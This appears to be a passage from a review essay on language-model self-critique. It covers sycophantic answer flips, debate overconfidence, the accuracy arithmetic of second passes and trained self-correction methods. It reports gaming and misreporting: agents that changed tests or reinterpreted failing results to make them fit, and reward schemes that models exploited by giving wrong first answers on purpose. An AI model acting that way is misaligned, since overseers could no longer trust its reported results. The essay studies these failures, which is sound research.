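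The flat statement corrected the most wrong answers only because it changed nearly every answer, right or wrong. The gap between wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned was widest, at 24.6 points, when the model judged both answers side by side. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and ask it to evaluate the two answers. A developer could present a first answer and its counterargument in the same way.

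Models also respond to features of an argument unrelated to its quality. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, models adopted the wrong option 46.3% of the time when they saw only the argument, and 65.8% when they also saw the arguing model's chain of thought. Replacing that chain of thought with meaningless padding of the same length was nearly as persuasive (62.3%), and repeating the conclusion many times was the most persuasive (70.9%). A long critique may therefore persuade a model partly because it is long.

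Expressing doubt without suggesting another answer has a much weaker effect than suggesting one. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model. When the user instead said that the model was wrong and named the opposite answer, 15% to 34% changed. These figures are rough, because the changes reported for the second prompt would lower average accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported accuracies fall by only 6.

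Rates like these may also depend on how the challenge is worded. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore used five wordings for each of four kinds of pushback. An effect seen in an earlier version of the study, which tested one small model, turned out to depend on the wording.

### When both sides expect to win

Models can also overrate a case that they have just argued. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. The two estimates should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. The models' average was 72.9% before they read any opposing speech and 83.3% by the final round. In 61.7% of the debates, both debaters' final estimates were above 75%.

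Average confidence also rose when models debated identical copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Some of the increase in confidence could come from timing, since each model rated its chance of winning after writing its newest speech and before seeing its opponent's. Expecting to win is also different from believing that one's side is correct. The models' roles probably explain why these models became surer of their side while those in *Who Flips?* changed their answers. The debaters had a side to defend, whereas the models in *Who Flips?* had to name the correct answer after reading an argument for only one side.

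A critic told to attack an answer is in the same position as a debater. If it overrates its case as debaters do, its confidence in an objection is weak evidence that the objection is sound. This is another reason to doubt the ratings that a model gives its own counterarguments when following Chang's prompts.

### When asking for objections does harm

Asking a system to argue against its own answers makes it less reliable if it can write a persuasive case for a false answer and then accept it. Suppose GPT-5.1 gets 80 of 100 questions right, then writes a one-sided counterargument to every answer and reconsiders. At the flip rate of 23.4% from *Who Flips?*, it would change about 19 right answers to wrong ones, and it would have to fix 19 of its 20 wrong answers to break even. A critic that can report no errors would probably do less damage, and so would a model with its reasoning switched on.

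Considering reasons on both sides can also lower accuracy. In another of Jittham's conditions, the models listed three reasons for their judgement and three against it, then judged again. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 3.5 points on average, even though nobody had contradicted them. Koriat and colleagues had found that listing reasons for and against made people's confidence more accurate, but Jittham measured the accuracy of the answers, not of confidence. The models were also poor at spotting fake reviews to begin with, so they had little knowledge to use when they reconsidered.

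A model is most likely to abandon its answer when it can't check the argument against it. In *Who Flips?*, the average flip rate was 21% for elementary mathematics, but 69% for virology, 75% for professional law and 81% for moral disputes.

Telling models to be more sceptical doesn't solve this. When Zhao, Li and colleagues instructed models to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims, the models adopted wrong options less often, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction can also suppress useful changes of mind. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports the same trade-off when models see other models' answers. Rewording the prompt made them more resistant to wrong answers only when it also made them less receptive to right ones.

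A system also can't rely on its confidence to decide when to keep an answer. Li and colleagues calculated a reasoning model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer. The scores clustered around 93.5% and separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. Adding these scores to the conversation to help GPT-5.1 keep its right answers worked no better than adding random numbers.

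Apart from training the model to make better decisions, the most promising fix is to give it a basis for the decision besides the argument. In *Conformity Mitigations*, reasoning before answering avoided the trade-off, but only in subjects where the model could work out the answer itself. The paper recommends that a model complete its own derivation before it sees the other answers. It also predicts that looking up a source or running a tool would help in other subjects, but it did not test this.

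## What a second pass does to accuracy

When a system reconsiders all of its answers, it fixes some and spoils others. Whether its score rises depends on the share of wrong answers it corrects (the recovery rate), the share of right answers it makes wrong (the harm rate), and how many of its first answers were right.

### Four outcomes and a break-even point

A right first answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong one can become right or stay wrong. Only the two flips change the score. The recovery rate applies to the wrong first answers and the harm rate to the right ones, so if *a* is the share of first answers that are right,

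change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate.

The two terms cancel when (1 − *a*) × recovery rate = *a* × harm rate. Collecting the terms in *a* on one side gives recovery rate = *a* × (recovery rate + harm rate), so

break-even accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate).

A second pass raises a system's accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. For given rates of correcting and spoiling, it therefore raises the score of a system that starts below a certain accuracy and lowers the score of one that starts above it. A system that is right 95% of the time must be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to keep the same score.

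Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports results for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model initially answered 2,921 correctly, or 89.3%. On the second pass it corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and changed 159 of its right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. At these rates, a second pass breaks even when starting accuracy is 0.350/(0.350 + 0.054), or about 87%. The model started just above that and lost 1.1 points. With the same rates on harder questions and a starting accuracy of 80%, it would have gained about 2.6 points.

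The table sets that result beside three others from the same study. The break-even points follow from Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
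| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger one, but it still gained the most accuracy because it started with so few right answers. Olmo fixed a smaller share of its errors than Llama-3.1-70B did, but it gained more accuracy because it left its right answers alone.

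### The dispute over correction without outside help

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it using the comments, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, but not all the scores measured accuracy. For dialogue replies, GPT-4's score went from 25.4 to 74.6. These figures are the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by the first and revised replies, with GPT-4 as the judge, so they measure which reply it preferred. On maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT commented that "everything looks good" on 94% of its maths solutions. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source told the models which answers were wrong.

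Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the optimism came from this kind of outside help. They examined intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no new information from people, tools or other models. Two earlier studies had reported large gains on reasoning questions, but their procedures used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, so the harm rate was zero and the formula could only give a gain or no change.

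Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains. They used the correct answers to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising, and its score on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guesses in place of the revisions would have raised it to about 88%. Each question has five options and the procedure allowed two revisions, so a model that knows its first choice was wrong and tries two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time.

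Without the correct answers, accuracy mostly fell.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Grade-school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
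| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4's losses are small. Huang and colleagues used only 200 questions per test for every model except GPT-3.5, so a four-point drop is eight questions. The drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on CommonSenseQA are far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so a prompt that invites doubt pushes the model towards one of them. The prompts they took from earlier work for GPT-3.5 included "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. They told Llama 2 that its answer could be correct or incorrect, but its accuracy still collapsed.

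Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine tests. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and refinement had raised the share ChatGPT used from 44% to 67%. However, the requirement to use every word was clear only in the later feedback, not in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words in its first answer, and self-critique then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

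Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They allowed that models may do better at revising style or removing unsafe content, because a model can often tell that a reply is inappropriate even when it can't find a mistake in the reply's logic. Others disputed even this limited conclusion, and *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite.

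### Handing the ruling to a program

If the model's judgement of its own answer is the weak step, replacing that judgement should bring the gains back. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, using puzzles that a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player chooses a colour for each point in a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the familiar words disguised.

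GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again using all the earlier attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a program judged the solutions. The table shows the share of 100 puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 judges its own answers | A program judges and says only "wrong" | A program judges up to 15 fresh answers |
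|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In a separate test of how well it judged answers, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so in the full procedure it would discard a good answer and continue to a worse one. It accepted few wrong colourings only because it rejected nearly everything. In Blocksworld, the one puzzle where judging its own work helped, it rejected 24 of 155 correct plans.

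The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against critique. In that test, GPT-4 received the same question repeatedly, with no criticism or record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. This did about as well as the version with feedback. More detailed feedback from the program made little difference except in Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty move raised the success rate to 87%, well above what fresh answers achieved. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit credited to critique came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. That conclusion fits three of the four puzzles, but the Blocksworld result suggests that an accurate objection can help more than another guess when the model is good enough at the task to use it.

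### The same computing time spent on extra samples

In tests by Huang and colleagues, one round of self-critique took three calls to the model, for an answer, a critique and a revision. A developer could instead use three calls to get three separate answers and take a vote. On grade-school maths, voting over three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%. One round of self-critique lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version from 75.9% to 75.1%.

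Huang and colleagues also compared voting with debate, in which several copies of a model answer, read one another's answers and then answer again. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine responses in all and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Debate beat a single answer, but Huang and colleagues attribute that gain to agreement among samples, since a debate ends up choosing among several answers much as a vote does. White and Antonakis had reached a similar conclusion about people in their reanalysis, where second guesses made after questioning the first helped no more than plain second guesses.

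Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. When Stechly and colleagues took a vote over 15 of GPT-4's answers to each puzzle, it solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% across four sets of puzzles, almost the same as with one answer. On problems like these, where a model is usually wrong in many different ways, extra samples help little without a way to identify the correct one.

### Twenty-nine open models

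All of those tests used models from 2023. Zhang repeated the basic experiment on 29 models with publicly available weights, including some trained to reason at length. The models answered questions from BoolQ, the grade-school maths set GSM8K, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Some models lack results on some tests, which leaves 82 combinations of model and test.

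| Test | Accuracy fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 8 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 16 | 2 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 14 | 3 |

A second pass raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. On BoolQ, the models started with accuracies between 78% and 91%, so a second pass could spoil many more answers than it could fix.

The largest changes on the other two tests are probably weak evidence about self-critique. Many first answers on GSM8K were far worse than they should have been. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from 2024, scored 40.9%, while GPT-3.5 had scored about 76% in 2023. In one of the runs that Zhang could trace, the model had only 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, for its answer, and the prompt was not in the chat format that such models are trained on. After a first attempt under such conditions, a second may help simply because the model gets another chance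 to do the sum. This applies to the largest gain on GSM8K, 25.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the losses look just as artificial. Devstral, a coding model, fell from 91% to 30% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. That is worse than chance, so many of its revised answers were either reversed or unreadable, and Zhang's scoring counts an unreadable answer as wrong. On Corr2Cause, three models started at exactly 84.77%, probably because they gave the same reply to every question, so their results are little use for judging the effect of a second pass.

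The wording of the request affects how many answers a second pass corrects and how many it spoils. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and tried five instructions, which ranged from telling the model to keep its answer unless the passage directly contradicted it, through a neutral request to double-check, to urging it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. Average accuracy fell under all five, and it fell least under the neutral prompt. The more forceful requests to switch spoiled more answers than they corrected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found the same tension across models. When they used prompts or worked examples to make a model better at fixing its errors, it could become worse at keeping its right answers. They improved both by changing the training data, which a user writing a prompt can't do.

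The other option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether a second pass was worth running, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether it had followed the required format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. Selective revision also saves computing time by skipping the second pass on the other answers.

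The rule for choosing which answers to revise did less well in other tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, revising everything reached 43.0% and the rule 43.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from revising rather than choosing. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the rule left it at 56.1%. In a separate comparison, the full rule's median gain over leaving every answer alone was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. A simpler rule that looked only at the format of the first answer did about as well, so these rules may partly be detecting badly formatted answers rather than doubtful ones.

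Zhang also reports problems with the records. Only two of the 82 combinations, both on GSM8K, have complete paired records of each first and revised answer. For most of the learned rules, Zhang could not confirm that the questions used for tuning were separate from those used for scoring, and so calls those results exploratory. Two sets of files also conflict. In one, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K falls from about 35.5% to 8.3% after revision, and in the other it rises from 35.5% to 36.1%. Zhang used the second set for the main results and published the conflict. The counts of how many models gained and lost still give a rough picture, but I would not rely on any single row. Tuning on the test questions could, for example, produce a figure like the 86.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

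### Which tasks benefit

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a second pass on several kinds of task, and accuracy improved on most of them. The clearest gains were on SAT, a logic puzzle that involves setting each variable to true or false so that a long formula is true. Finding the right values is hard, but checking them only takes substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

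Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is a useful contrast. Stav and colleagues report changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong as shares of all questions. Dividing the first by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the recovery rate, and dividing the second by the share that were right gives the harm rate.

| Model | SAT: recovery rate | SAT: harm rate | Humanity's Last Exam: recovery rate | Humanity's Last Exam: harm rate |
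|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers, yet every model's score rose. They had so few right answers to lose that correcting even a small share of their wrong ones more than made up for the losses. DeepSeek, for example, went from 13.5% to 20.0%. Scores that low on multiple-choice questions are close to what guessing would produce, and a model that starts below the guessing rate can improve just by guessing again. The SAT gains are much better evidence that the models found real faults.

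Stav and colleagues also had two AI judges rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each task in a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The ratings correlated with the average gain from a second pass (0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). A second pass did not help, and sometimes reduced accuracy, on tasks such as recommending a film, which involve little reasoning and have no clear way to verify an answer.

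Even when answers are easy to check, the model has to be able to check them reliably. Checking a graph colouring is as mechanical as checking a SAT solution, but GPT-4 rejected 96% of its correct colourings. The newer models evidently can check SAT solutions reliably, and so can a short program, with a harm rate of zero.

When a task has no right answer, a model may revise its response simply because someone asked it to. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models gained slightly, so the problem may be specific to this model and game. A developer can easily detect it, because a 99% revision rate is visible without knowing any correct answers.

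Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second pass with extra samples, an important control. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with another simple alternative, asking the model to reason step by step. The results are averages over several models, with about 100 questions per test.

| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-Refine |
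|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5% | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Harder maths | 75.1% | 72.6% | 81.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 18.6% | 16.5% | 40.7% |
| Everyday knowledge | 80.0% | 78.0% | 81.1% |

Tie and colleagues call step-by-step reasoning competitive, and on grade-school maths it matched Self-Refine with a fraction of the compute. But it beat the plain prompt on only two of seven tests, while Self-Refine beat the plain prompt on all six tests it was run on. The largest gain, on science questions, is suspicious because the plain prompt scored below the 25% that guessing gives on the usual four-option version. Models that already reason at length gained little from any of the methods and took much longer.

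### Models that test their own work

Recent studies of mathematics and programming are more favourable, partly because the models have better ways to check their answers. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), four models produced 680 answers, of which 393 were wrong. Self-Refine fixed 17.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of the right ones, raising accuracy by 8.1 points. It would therefore lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 79%, unless that model spoiled a smaller share of its right answers. A method in which an agent directs the checking of each solution's steps fixed 38.7% of the wrong answers.

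Programming agents can go further and run the code they have written. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official test on it. They could then compare what the agent concluded from its own checks with whether the solution worked.

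The agents checked their work after more than 99% of first solutions, although their basic instructions didn't require it. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end.

| Agent's model | First solution right | Final solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Right when the check found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 78.7% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% |
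| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 26.6% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% |

When an agent's check reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. A check that found no error was much less informative. For GPT-5.5, it raised the chance that the solution was right from 49% to only 64%.

The strongest agents detected a smaller share of their errors than the weakest ones, which fits Li's hypothesis that better models make errors that are harder to detect. But they were far better at repairing errors, probably because repairing a solution takes much the same skill as writing one. Luo and colleagues classified only the first round of checks, where detection and repair account for about 19 of the 29 points that GPT-5.5 gained. The rest presumably came from later rounds.

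These gains are larger than any in the studies of revision without outside help, but they measure something different. An agent that intends to run its code may treat its first complete version as a draft, which would lower the starting accuracy. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether a fresh attempt at the whole task would have done as well with the same resources. They also relied on three AI judges to decide when each first solution was complete and what the checks found. On 20 cases that people reviewed, the judges were fully correct between 77% and 87% of the time.

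An agent that tests its own code still chooses what to run and how to read the result. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed programs for finite element analysis, a way of simulating how objects bend and break under load. The agents had tested all of them inadequately. In 55% of cases, they both tried too few situations and relied on general signs of correctness that a wrong program can also show. In 12%, a test revealed a discrepancy, and the agent changed the test or reinterpreted the result to make it fit. In another 6%, the agent altered the program after testing and submitted the new version unchecked. One such change produced a negative total for permanent deformation, which is physically impossible. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the agents' tests caught a fault before submission.

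Models that check their work repeatedly may also continue past their best version. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a small test by the startup TryAI in which four models copied two famous paintings with simulated pencils and could inspect their work at any time. All eight drawings ended below their best score. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times but came closest to the original at around the fifth review.

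Chance would produce some of that. If a score varied at random over 20 versions, the last version would be the best only one time in 20. The drawings show that always submitting the latest version can mean discarding a better one, but they don't prove that reviewing made them worse on average. Self-Refine also normally submits the latest version, although on a few tasks the model scores each version and chooses among them. With a reliable score from outside the model, a system could keep its best version, so further revision would not make its final answer worse.

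## Training a system to argue against itself

Prompts that get a model to fix more of its errors also tend to make it change more right answers to wrong ones. Training might help the model fix errors without losing right answers, because it changes how the model weighs an objection instead of only telling it to be more or less doubtful. But training needs a signal that separates good critiques and revisions from bad ones, and the methods differ mainly in where they get that signal.

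### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

The first large use of self-critique for safety came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify specific ways its reply is harmful, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After another instruction to remove the harmful content, it revises its reply to advise against the hacking.

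The researchers wrote 16 principles, each with its own wording of the two instructions, and picked one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. Then they trained a fresh model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. They left the critiques out of this training data, so the new model learned to give the better reply directly rather than to criticise a bad one.

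A separate model, trained on people's preferences, scored the replies as less harmful but also less helpful after each revision. When Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were still usually less harmful. Asking for a revision without a critique gave worse results in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably show why a reply changed.

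The critique instruction is worded as if the reply were always harmful. That caused few problems here, because the prompts were chosen to produce harmful replies, and a large model can remove harmful content without explaining well what is wrong with it. Huang and colleagues argued that models can't correct their own reasoning, but they made an exception for this kind of task.

### Why corrected examples are not enough

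The obvious way to teach a model to correct its reasoning is to train it to imitate many examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answered each of 500 competition maths problems, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The table shows the results as shares of all the problems, with the researchers' own method, SCoRe, in the last row.

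| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
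| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on its own successful corrections changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right reduced these errors, but in one case the model stopped changing its answers at all.

The examples also go out of date, because they contain the mistakes of the model that produced them and the model makes different mistakes as it learns. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on paired answers got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a critic trained in rounds, which was usually better at criticising the previous round's reasoning than its current reasoning.

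Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch, because the model practises on answers it has just written. But a model rewarded for a correct second answer can learn either to correct mistakes or to get the first answer right and repeat it. Both work equally well on the training problems, and repeating is easier to learn. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning improved both answers but left the gap in accuracy between them unchanged.

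SCoRe tries to make correction the more attractive option. In the first stage, only the second answer earns reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, with an added

bonus = *α* × (score of second answer − score of first answer),

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If *α* is 2, two right answers earn 2, a correction earns 3, and spoiling a right answer costs 1 overall. A correction is therefore worth more than being right twice, so a model could profit by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Penalties for drifting from the original model work against this, and the accuracy of first answers in fact rose.

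Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. A second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before the training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of right answers spoiled fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On a programming test with another Gemini model, however, most of the improvement came from corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

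SCoRe also outperformed voting over the same number of independent answers, a comparison that many studies of self-critique leave out. With 32 solutions per maths problem, voting gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and correcting each one gained 10.5. However, *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the first stage of SCoRe's training collapsed on small models, with the reward falling to zero, possibly because those models had so little ability to correct themselves to begin with.

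### Self-Disagreement

SCoRe trains a model to revisit its answer but doesn't require it to consider an argument against that answer. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), from Microsoft Research, adds that step with a method called Self-Disagreement.

The model first answers a question. In a separate context, the same model sees the question and the answer, but not the correct solution, and argues against the answer even if it looks right. It usually ends by proposing its own answer. Back in the original conversation, the model reads the objection, judges whether the proposed answer is correct, and gives a final answer. A program compares all three answers with the known solution, which also shows whether the model judged the proposed answer correctly.

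The reward for one run is the sum of these parts:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 0.4 for a right ruling
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the objection's answer were both wrong
- −0.5 for a harmful flip
- −0.5 for ending on a wrong answer after a right objection to a wrong first answer

If the program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the whole run scores −0.75. This prevents the model from avoiding a ruling. The table applies the reward to the razor problem, where the right price is 25 cents.

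| First answer | Objection's answer | Ruling on the objection | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | Incorrect | 25 | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| 25 | 75 | Correct | 75 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 75 | 25 | Correct | 25 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| 75 | 25 | Incorrect | 75 | −0.5 |
| 75 | 50 | Incorrect | 25 | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 |
| 75 | 50 | Incorrect | 75 | 0.4 |

The reward is 1.9 higher when the model accepts a right objection or rejects a wrong one than when it does the opposite, so it doesn't favour either response in general. A model can't get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong first answer instead of a right one, as it could under SCoRe's bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models exploit rewards for corrections in this way during their work, so they checked the accuracy of first answers and found that it did not fall.

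The model tries each question eight times, and training raises the probability of the runs that score above their group's average. Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the 476 of 2,629 questions that the original model got right on more than 5% and at most 60% of 32 tries. The model would seldom have an error to correct on easier questions, and it would have no right answer to defend on harder ones.

The objection receives no reward, and training never directly adjusts the model towards or away from the objections it wrote. The same network writes the objections and the answers, so if the objections shared in the reward, the network could get a higher reward by writing weak ones. Rewarding objections for winning the argument would instead train the network to write persuasive cases for false answers.

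Although the objections earned no reward, a panel of three AI judges found 67% of them substantive. During training, the objection reached the right answer in 38% of cases where the first answer was wrong, and failed to reach it in 57% of cases where the first answer was right. Neither always accepting the objections nor always rejecting them would have worked well, so the model had to judge each one.

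### What the training achieved

Abbasloo and Cheng tested the trained models on nine public benchmarks, where each model answered, argued against its answer and answered again. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B gave the right final answer 50.0% of the time before training and 55.9% after, and it improved on all nine benchmarks. Google's Gemma-2 9B rose from 19.9% to 37.8%.

Despite these gains, the trained models' final answers were barely more accurate than their first ones. Before training, Qwen's first answers were right 53.3% of the time, and arguing with itself lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points. After training, its first answers were right 55.6% of the time and its final answers 55.9%. For Gemma, arguing with itself lowered accuracy by 7.1 points before training and raised it by 0.9 afterwards. The training removed the harm, but a user would have lost very little accuracy by stopping at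 the first answer.

Objections from other models were more useful than a model's own. The models answered 327 questions not used in training, and each answer was challenged by 15 other models, a frozen copy of the untrained model and the model itself. When GPT-5.5 wrote the objections, the trained Qwen reached 81.4%, which was 8.4 points higher than it would have scored by either always keeping its own answers or always adopting GPT-5.5's. With its own objections, the gain was 0.4 points. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that critics from other model families help most.

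Abbasloo and Cheng also changed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen. In one version, they replaced every objection with a fixed passage that called the solution insufficiently rigorous but named no defect. The gain on the nine benchmarks fell from 5.9 points to 2.7, so practice at withstanding mere contradiction accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest may not come entirely from the content of the objections. A passage that proposes no answer also makes the ruling the same every time, so the model can't learn to tell right objections from wrong ones.

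In another version, the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the objections during training. The gain was 5.1 points, no better than with the model's own objections, and a second model had to run throughout training. This is compatible with the result for GPT-5.5, because a stronger objector helps a trained model answer a particular question, but a model can learn how to judge objections from its own.

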